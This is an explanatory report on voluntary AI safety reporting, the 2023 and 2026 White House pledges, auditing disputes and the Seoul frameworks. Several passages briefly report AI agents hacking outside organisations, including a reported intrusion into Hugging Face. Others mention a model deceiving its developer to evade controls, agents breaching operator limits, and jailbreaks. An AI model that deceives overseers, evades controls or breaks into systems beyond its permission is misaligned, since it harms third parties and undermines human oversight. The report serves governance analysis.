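# Voluntary reporting, model evaluation and incident sharing by AI developers: what they can and cannot achieve

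## Voluntary schemes and how to judge their effect

Voluntary reporting by AI developers means telling governments, other companies or the public about a model's abilities, test results and failures when no law requires it. Governments and industry bodies direct most of their requests to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They ask these companies to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, let outsiders run their own tests, and report when something goes wrong. A company that breaks these promises may lose some reputation, but breaking them carries no legal penalty in itself.

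Legislators have since made some of this reporting compulsory. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers to report serious incidents, and a California law, SB 53, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in these laws with others and found that most policy-oriented ones, including the EU's, count only harm that has already happened. Much of what a developer learns about its own models has not led to harm, and the developer still chooses whether to disclose it.

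Voluntary schemes involve four activities, which give outsiders different things to judge a company by. A pledge is a public promise that outsiders can hold a company to, such as the one seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Publishing information means releasing documents such as system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, or safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the point at which it acts. The company writes these documents and decides what goes into them. In outside testing, an external evaluator, such as a government institute, non-profit, auditor or rival company, produces some of the evidence, though usually on terms the developer has agreed to. Incident reporting concerns a particular event and depends on the developer noticing and disclosing it.

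### Incidents, near misses and the two ways of passing them on

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. This definition follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose list of harms covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of the laws protecting them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, an AI agent wiping a hospital's prescription records would be an incident if a patient got the wrong drug as a result, but a near miss if a pharmacist noticed in time and restored the records from a backup.

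Definitions differ on whether an incident must involve actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", so the hospital's near miss would qualify. It would not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. Control incidents, in which an AI agent breaches its operator's limits without instruction, may also involve no harm. Because of these differences, nobody can simply add up or compare counts from different schemes.

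The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice from a company to a designated government body that a qualifying event has occurred. It is usually required by law, although a company can also report voluntarily.

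The distinction matters most for near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary information sharing, arguing that a broad duty to report would overwhelm authorities with trivial cases and make companies more guarded with one another. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because they would have to comply with any such duty. Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose work Sidhu and colleagues discuss, argue for compulsory reporting of every incident and near miss. A related argument for broad reporting is that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in aggregate. The Forum's worry about volume is reasonable, but if companies share a near miss only through a private channel, no one outside that channel learns about it.

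### Who pays for a report and who gains from it

A company that reports a failure bears the cost, while the benefit goes to everyone who can learn from the report. If news of a near miss saved nine other developers $1 million each but cost the reporting company $3 million in legal advice, bad press and lost contracts, the industry as a whole would gain $6 million. The reporting company, which already knew the lesson, would lose $3 million, so it would have a good commercial reason to keep quiet.

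Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe several risks that a developer takes by reporting. Competitors may learn commercial secrets from the report. Customers may think less of a company that admits to a problem than of one that says nothing. Plaintiffs may use the admission in court. The developer may also take these risks and find that its rivals do not report. Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute information receive any from the others. This would discourage free-riding within the industry, but it would not make developers weigh the benefit to hospitals, software users or anyone else outside it.

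The prospect of regulatory action can also discourage voluntary disclosure. In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, after judging the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a press report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By December the Commission was close to opening formal investigations, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had good reason to ask, and silence might not have protected the companies, since the victims were other organisations. Still, another developer could conclude that voluntary disclosure leads to investigation. To address this concern, participants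 in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which are rules, familiar from aviation, that protect those who report from some of the legal consequences of what they report.

Competition can also discourage laboratories from publishing safety warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders patch the vulnerable software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor may infer from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up. Laboratories with more valuable leads have more to lose if a competitor speeds up, so they withhold findings more often. In Ding's numerical illustration, advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings and others publish 28%,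 and a warning prompts the competitor to accelerate 61% of the time. Ding chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data.

One developer's disclosure may already have changed another's release schedule. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding points out that public records cannot establish whether the announcement altered OpenAI's schedule.

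### Why silence should give a company away

Two economists concluded in 1981 that sellers who know how good their product is have reason to disclose it, whereas the argument above implies that voluntary disclosure should be rare. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that could each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the box has no label, the buyer assumes it is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them.

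The process economists call unravelling works the same way for AI developers. Suppose five developers have safety levels of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own level and can prove it. Outsiders know the spread of levels but not which developer has which, so they rate every silent developer at the average level of the silent group. Each developer wants the highest possible rating, minus any cost of disclosure. At first, all five are silent.

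| Developers still silent | Credit each receives | Who speaks if disclosure is free | Who speaks if disclosure costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 | 80 (nets 65) and 100 (nets 85) |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 (nets 45) |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 | Nobody (40 would net only 25) |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody | Not reached |

When disclosure is free, the two best developers disclose first, because outsiders would otherwise assume they are average. This lowers the average of the developers who are still silent, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on. Only the lowest-scoring developer, at 20, stays silent, and outsiders can infer its score because it is the only one left.

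If disclosure costs 15, the process stops early. The developers at 20 and 40 both stay silent and receive a credit of 30, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. At a cost of 25, the developer at 60 also stays silent. Above 40, even the safest developer does better by staying silent. Lawsuits, regulators and rivals all raise this cost, while a safe harbour lowers it.

Besides the problem of cost, the argument relies on conditions that AI development meets poorly. Grossman limited it to statements that a buyer can easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world does not qualify, and a developer's claim that its model would give no real help to a bioterrorist is much more like the doctor's claim. For qualities that are hard to check, Grossman's answer was a warranty. A carmaker cannot easily prove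 that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. A voluntary commitment carries no penalty, so it is not a warranty in this sense.

Readers must also notice what is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that his proof in effect assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Few readers of a system card could tell which tests a company ran but left out. If outsiders in the example kept crediting every silent developer with 60, the original average, only the developers at 80 and 100 would gain by disclosing, even if disclosure cost nothing. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A busy official reading a long technical document is in much the same position as that buyer.

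Finally, unlike the apple seller, who has counted the apples, an AI developer may not know its own safety level or even be aware of its own incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. A developer's ignorance also makes it easier for others to stay silent. A sixth developer in the example might have run no tests, while outsiders put its level at 60. It has nothing to disclose, so it is always in the silent group. With the developers at 20 and 40 also in the group, the average is 40, and the developer at 40 no longer gains anything by disclosing, even if disclosure is free. Not testing can then become attractive. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal obligation to disclose test results might deter some developers from rigorous testing.

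How much developers disclose under a voluntary scheme depends on how much they stand to lose by disclosing, how easily outsiders can check what they disclose, and whether anyone reacts when they stay silent. These vary from scheme to scheme, so theory alone is not enough to predict it.

### Compliance, additional effect and risk

Three questions apply to every scheme: did the companies do what they promised, did the scheme lead any of them to do something they would not have done otherwise, and did risk fall? People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

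Compliance is the easiest to study. Studying it requires a promise specific enough to check and some evidence of what the company did. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them. They attributed many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the pledges. A zero in such a study can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and published nothing about it. A full score may not reflect any action, since many companies met the indicators on watermarking audio and images simply because they made no models that produce them.

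To measure a scheme's additional effect, a researcher needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what the company would have done without the scheme. Suppose a company meets 80% of its pledge. If it would have met 75% anyway, the pledge added five percentage points, but if it would have met only 30%, the pledge added fifty. The score is 80% in both cases, so even careful scoring cannot distinguish them. A low score can also accompany a large effect, because a company that meets only 50% of its pledge may have met none of it without the scheme.

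Wang and colleagues had reasons to suspect that some of the compliance they measured would have happened without the pledge. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which the researchers attributed to market forces, and companies would probably describe what a new product can do anyway. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for those that signed that September. Both groups had signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers guessed that the early signers' business practices already fitted the pledge better. The researchers recommended that signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly to make clear what they had changed.

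Researchers can use a company's practices before it signed as a baseline, though practices across the whole industry may have been changing at the time. They can also compare signers with companies that did not sign, but the signers may have been more careful to begin with. Combining the two comparisons is better. If signers rose from 40% to 70% on some measure while comparable non-signers rose from 35% to 60%, the signers gained five percentage points more. That is a fair estimate of the pledge's effect if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, but it will be too low if the non-signers were copying the signers. Internal records, such as a memo showing that a company delayed a release because of a commitment, could be more direct evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

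Judging whether risk fell is even harder, because the obvious measure, the number of reported incidents, depends on how willing people are to report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. If companies report 10% of 100 incidents one year and 30% of 60 incidents the next, reports rise from 10 to 18 even though incidents fall by 40%. To interpret such figures, researchers need independent estimates of the share of incidents that goes unreported and of how much people used AI in each year. Incident counts cannot show whether the risk has fallen for catastrophes that have never happened.

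More reporting can come with more risk. In Ding's model, a laboratory whose only reward for a warning is a lower chance of a shared accident warns only when doing so does more good than harm, so purely voluntary warnings make everyone safer. Outside rewards for reporting can change this result. In the numerical illustration, a larger reward raises the share of dangerous findings that advanced laboratories publish from 18% to 33%, and the competitor now accelerates after every warning. Compared with no warnings, warnings under the smaller reward cut the chance of an accident by about 0.02 percentage points, while those under the larger reward raise it by about 0.08 percentage points.

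The most convincing evidence that risk fell usually comes from individual cases. For example, one company reports a way around a model's safeguards, another company repairs its own model, and testers retry the attack and fail. Each step leaves a record that someone can check without knowing the total number of incidents. Without such a case, a rising number of reports is weak evidence of safety because, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk.

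## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The White House has twice persuaded leading AI companies to sign a safety pledge, under President Biden in 2023 and under President Trump in 2026. Neither pledge penalizes companies that break it. Researchers have scored the companies on each promise in the 2023 pledge, and their findings suggest what to look for in the 2026 pledge, whose first deadlines fall on 31 December.

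### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the White House pledge on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. The three-page text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust.

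On safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities or behaviour. Their own staff and outside experts would examine risks involving weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, bias and models copying themselves. The companies also promised to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

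On security, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, for example through bug bounties.

Four promises concerned public trust. The companies said they would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. Only the second promise required them to tell the public about their models.

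A scope clause narrowed these commitments considerably. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. The companies therefore did not promise to red-team the models that people were already using. The clause also left unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the time of each new release. If it meant July 2023, later models would be covered as the technology improved. If it meant the time of release, a company had to act only when its new model was more powerful than everyone else's, and a company that always trailed the leaders never had to act. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, so a company behind the frontier still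 had to test its next improvement.

The text had other gaps. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that nothing in it connected the results of red-teaming to the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. The companies agreed to release weights "only when intended", but the text gave no guidance on when release would be appropriate. They also made no promise to mark AI-generated text.

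Ee and O'Brien did see one early result. Five days after the July signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a body of the kind the signatories had promised to establish or join. Five days is too short to create an industry association, so the four companies had presumably planned it beforehand. The pledge negotiations may have prompted them to do so, or they may have pledged something they already intended to do.

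The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the pledges.

### From a promise to a score

Wang and colleagues made the fullest check on what happened next. They asked 30 yes-or-no questions about each of 16 companies, a total of 480 judgements, and took each question from the wording of the pledge. They collected the main documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Two scorers gave a source and a quotation for every score, and the whole team discussed and settled the 117 items on which the scorers disagreed.

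One of the 30 questions was whether a company shared information with governments. The researchers gave the point only for information that the company had not made public, which ruled out testimony to Congress. They also did not count selling AI systems to government agencies or dealing with enforcement investigations. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, but the researchers found no evidence that members used it to give the government non-public information, so membership did not count. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 1 because each had signed a memorandum that let the Institute examine its models directly. The other 14 companies scored 0, for an average of 12.5%.

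Google was one of the 14. It passed the other three questions on information sharing, giving it 75% for that commitment, and 23 of the 30 questions overall, or 76.7%. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for agreeing to give access. A yes-or-no score cannot measure how much the Institute learned as a result.

The companies averaged 52% across all the questions in Wang and colleagues' published paper and 53% in an earlier version. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, or four points out of 30, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

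| Commitment | Average score | Detail behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, and most passed for that reason |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection passed on empowering trust and safety teams |
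| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two shared information with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the pledge named |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company passed on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

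The average score for protecting model weights depends on how Palantir is scored. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their abstract and list Palantir among the 11 companies at zero. Elsewhere they give 22.9%, the average if Palantir gets all three points, as it does in their detailed scores. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had each earned two of the three.

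The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership itself raised their scores, because the Forum counted as a body for sharing information about risks, but a single point adds only 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the gap.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%. This gap largely repeats the finding about Forum members, since six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum by the time of the scoring. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average, so signing early does not seem to have helped much by itself. The Forum's members include the developers of the best-known models and probably already had more of the testing staff and published documentation that earned points.

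### Silence, generosity and the missing baseline

A company that scored zero on a commitment may have acted on it without publishing proof, which seven of the eight commitments did not require. A zero is weaker evidence of inaction if the company had a good reason not to publish.

Companies had a reason for secrecy about model weights, since a detailed account of how they guard them could help a thief. Some of the zeros for weights may therefore reflect caution. The researchers reply that at least one company met each of the three requirements, which suggests that the others could disclose more without harm. Keeping a bug bounty secret makes no sense, because outsiders will not look for a reward they have never heard of. The eight zeros for bug bounties are therefore much better evidence that the companies had no programme clearly covering their AI systems.

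The scoring could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though its end-to-end encryption of messages hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it.

A point is also weak evidence of quality. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought such programmes arguably still complied, because the promise was so vague. Wang and colleagues,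 using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for rewarding reports of flaws. OpenAI may have widened its programme in the meantime, but the assessments also differed in method, since Wang and colleagues checked whether a programme included AI systems, while Stein-Perlman looked at which problems it would pay for.

Testing raises the same difficulty. OpenAI scored 100% on red-teaming, but Transformer cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The score and the report can both be accurate, because none of the 30 questions covers how long a company spent on its tests or whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

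There is also no baseline from before the pledge, and the search method makes this problem worse. The researchers asked the AI search tool for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, which was more than six months before the first companies signed and 18 months before Apple did. A company could therefore earn a point for something it had done before it made the pledge.

This problem is partly fixable. Wang and colleagues released the evidence for every score, so another researcher could date each document and separate the points companies earned before signing from those they earned afterwards. The later points might still have other causes, such as competition or customer demand, so their total would be an upper limit on the pledge's effect.

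### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues draw three lessons for governments that write such pledges. One is that a commitment should be precise, so that everyone knows its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The promise to protect children is not precise enough, because it could mean preventing a model from generating abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot, and a company could do one and neglect the other.

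Commitments should also fit the companies making them. All 16 companies signed essentially the same text, although some did little model development and had few weights to protect. The researchers prefer a separate pledge for each company or each role in the industry. They point to a 2024 White House pledge on sexual images made without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

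Finally, outsiders should be able to verify what companies did. The researchers recommend a six-month report in which each company lists its actions under each promise. Anthropic already keeps a web page of this kind. But a company's own account is only a starting point. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on information sharing by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers did not count public documents towards that promise. Salesforce cited a bug bounty but did not specify that it covered AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point.

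### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, six companies signed a new pledge at the White House. The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, bears the signatures of President Trump and of executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Much of its wording appears in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It has four parts, which the signatories call layers of controls and audits:

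- Each company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
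- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), but the accord itself creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as "morally binding". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

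Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both had signed in July 2023 and had finished among the top six in the scoring. Of the 16 companies that made the Biden-era pledge, 11 are missing from the new one, and xAI is the only newcomer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. A company that writes its own pledge knows what it can deliver, which may make the promises more realistic, but it also has a strong incentive to leave out anything it would find hard to do.

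The accord is more precise than the 2023 text in one respect. It calls for an external auditor and a board committee, which a company either has or lacks, whereas nobody could say for certain when a company had "advanced privacy". The accord is much less definite about the contents of each layer. The signatories promised "robust" controls without saying how to measure robustness, and, like the 2023 signatories, they did not say what result would require them to delay or withdraw a model.

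The accord is also better targeted, since it addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models. However, it gives Nvidia, best known as a chipmaker, the same four duties as OpenAI and Anthropic. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the signatories is also a weakness.

The new accord is harder to verify than the 2023 pledges. In 2023 the companies promised to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. None of the four layers in the new accord requires a company to publish anything. The monitoring team and the auditor report failures to the company's own board, which does not have to tell anyone else. Someone who repeated the scoring exercise using only public documents might struggle to distinguish a diligent company from an idle one.

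The earlier study provides a rough baseline for the new pledge. Five of the six signatories, all but xAI, were among the 16 companies in the study, and by the end of 2024 all five had earned the point for using outside experts to red-team their models. An additional effect is most likely to come from having outsiders assess a company's own controls, which would go further than testing its models. There may also be more room for change in how much authority safety staff have, since only Google among the five had earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

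### The December deadlines

The September text contained no dates. The administration's AI task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, took up the matter. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

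On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies. SpaceX now appeared in place of xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay or stop a release |
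| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may examine and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls themselves must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How demanding the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to have met and checked compliance | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

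The dates make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. A signatory with no auditor on 1 January has missed a deadline it agreed to, and a journalist can ask why. None of the eight commitments of 2023 had a deadline.

The pledges reveal much less about a company that does the minimum. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has met the deadline, even if the auditor takes two years to report or finds serious faults that the public never hears about. The commitment to a board review is weaker still, because the companies promised only to "aim" to hold the meeting. Of the five items, only the roadmap involves announcing anything.

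The companies could fill much of this gap with little effort by naming their auditors, saying what the auditors will examine, and publishing a summary of the findings and of what each company changed in response. If they followed the recommendation from the 2023 pledges and reported six months after signing, the first reports would appear at the end of March 2027, two months after the last of the current deadlines. Those reports would be most useful if they also listed the teams, audits and board committees each company had before September 2026.

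### Who counts as an independent auditor

A dispute over the third layer began before the deadlines arrived. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune, the head of the assessment firm Schellman objected that the accord requires independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise with a thorough examination and another with a superficial one, and customers would have no way to tell the difference.

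Avani Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and is then hired to judge them, so it would be assessing its own work. In another of her examples, the developer and the evaluator agree on a narrow scope. The evaluator reports favourably on the few controls it has examined, and customers take the report as approval of the whole system. The hardest case is when an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope. An evaluator that depends on the developer for future work has a reason to give way.

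Her remedies are familiar from financial auditing. Assessors would need minimum qualifications and would disclose commercial ties before starting, explain their methods and submit to outside quality checks. She accepts that accountants and security assessors may not understand how advanced models behave, and that model experts may not know how to examine a company's internal controls, so a good assessment may need both.

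Desai has a commercial interest in the outcome, which the article discloses. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule that favoured accredited assessors would bring it business, possibly at the expense of non-profit evaluators and academic groups. That is a reason to be careful with her proposed solution, but her description of the problem is easier to trust because anyone can compare it with the text. The companies promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but they can choose the auditor, pay it and negotiate what it sees.

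The wording also limits what even a perfectly independent auditor could establish, because the auditor's task is to assess whether a company's controls are operating as intended. If a company decides to check one in every hundred actions that its AI agents take, it passes as long as the auditor confirms that it does so. The companies did not promise to have anyone outside assess whether checking one in a hundred is enough to catch a dangerous agent. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so the company with the least demanding standards could get the best audit result.

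### A flexible first step or a substitute for law

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that they are quick. Congress has not agreed on an AI law, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, described consensus as "elusive" and an earlier set of congressional proposals as obsolete. A pledge can take effect in weeks and be revised when the technology changes. Several people who spoke to Transformer in 2024 said that a pledge also lets policymakers try out a rule before making it compulsory. If six companies hire auditors in six different ways, legislators will learn something about which arrangement works.

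Many of the people involved also presented the 2026 accord this way. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called it a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but noted that other questions remained unanswered. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force may go further and let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Such a body could supply the definitions that the accord lacks, but the companies that have to meet the standards would also be writing them.

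Trump gave a different reason for relying on the companies, saying that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. That reason is in tension with the accord, which depends on outside auditors doing something close to that.

Critics doubt that developers will keep their promises when competition gives them reason to break them. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had said of the 2023 pledges that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Like Desai, Painter works in a field that such a requirement would enlarge.

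Microsoft's position is harder to attribute to that kind of self-interest. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which Microsoft published in the same month as the deadlines, called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to assessment by qualified third parties. Microsoft declined to sign the voluntary accord and then asked for stricter rules than the accord contains. It may hope that such rules would burden its rivals at the frontier more than itself. Even so, its stance weakens the claim that large AI companies will accept nothing stricter than a light pledge.

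Much of the disagreement is about whether a pledge leads to law or takes its place. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the commitments would become a building block for regulation or a blocker. The companies had promised to keep to them until regulation arrived, and more than three years later the federal government has asked for another pledge. This weakens the argument that pledges are useful because they can be made faster than laws. A temporary measure is easy to defend while lawmakers prepare a permanent one, but in September 2026 the president still opposed federal legislation. The second pledge does not prove that the first one delayed a law, since Congress might have failed to agree anyway.

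## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

In May 2024, ten months after the first White House pledge, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea asked developers to decide in advance which test results should stop a release, and to make those decisions public. Sixteen companies agreed to do so by publishing safety frameworks. Neither White House pledge specifies such results.

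### What the companies promised in Seoul

The companies made their promises at the AI Seoul Summit, and the terms appear in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to:

1. Assess the severe risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them.
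3. Explain how it would keep risks below the thresholds.
4. Explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Publish all this, except for details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

The original signatories included most of the leading American developers and companies from Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The UK government announced that the frameworks would be ready before the AI Action Summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025.

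The deadline made the promise to publish easy to check, but the promise to stop is harder because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". One company could set its threshold at a model that helps a biology student make a known pathogen, and another at a model that designs a new pathogen by itself. Both would be keeping the promise, even though the second would have to stop much later, if ever.

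### From threshold to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework illustrates how the parts of a safety framework fit together, because OpenAI took a model called GPT-6 Astra through every stage of it in the summer of 2026.

**Threshold.** OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares 12 company frameworks, quotes their definitions. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never intends to release the model. In biology, for instance,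 a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

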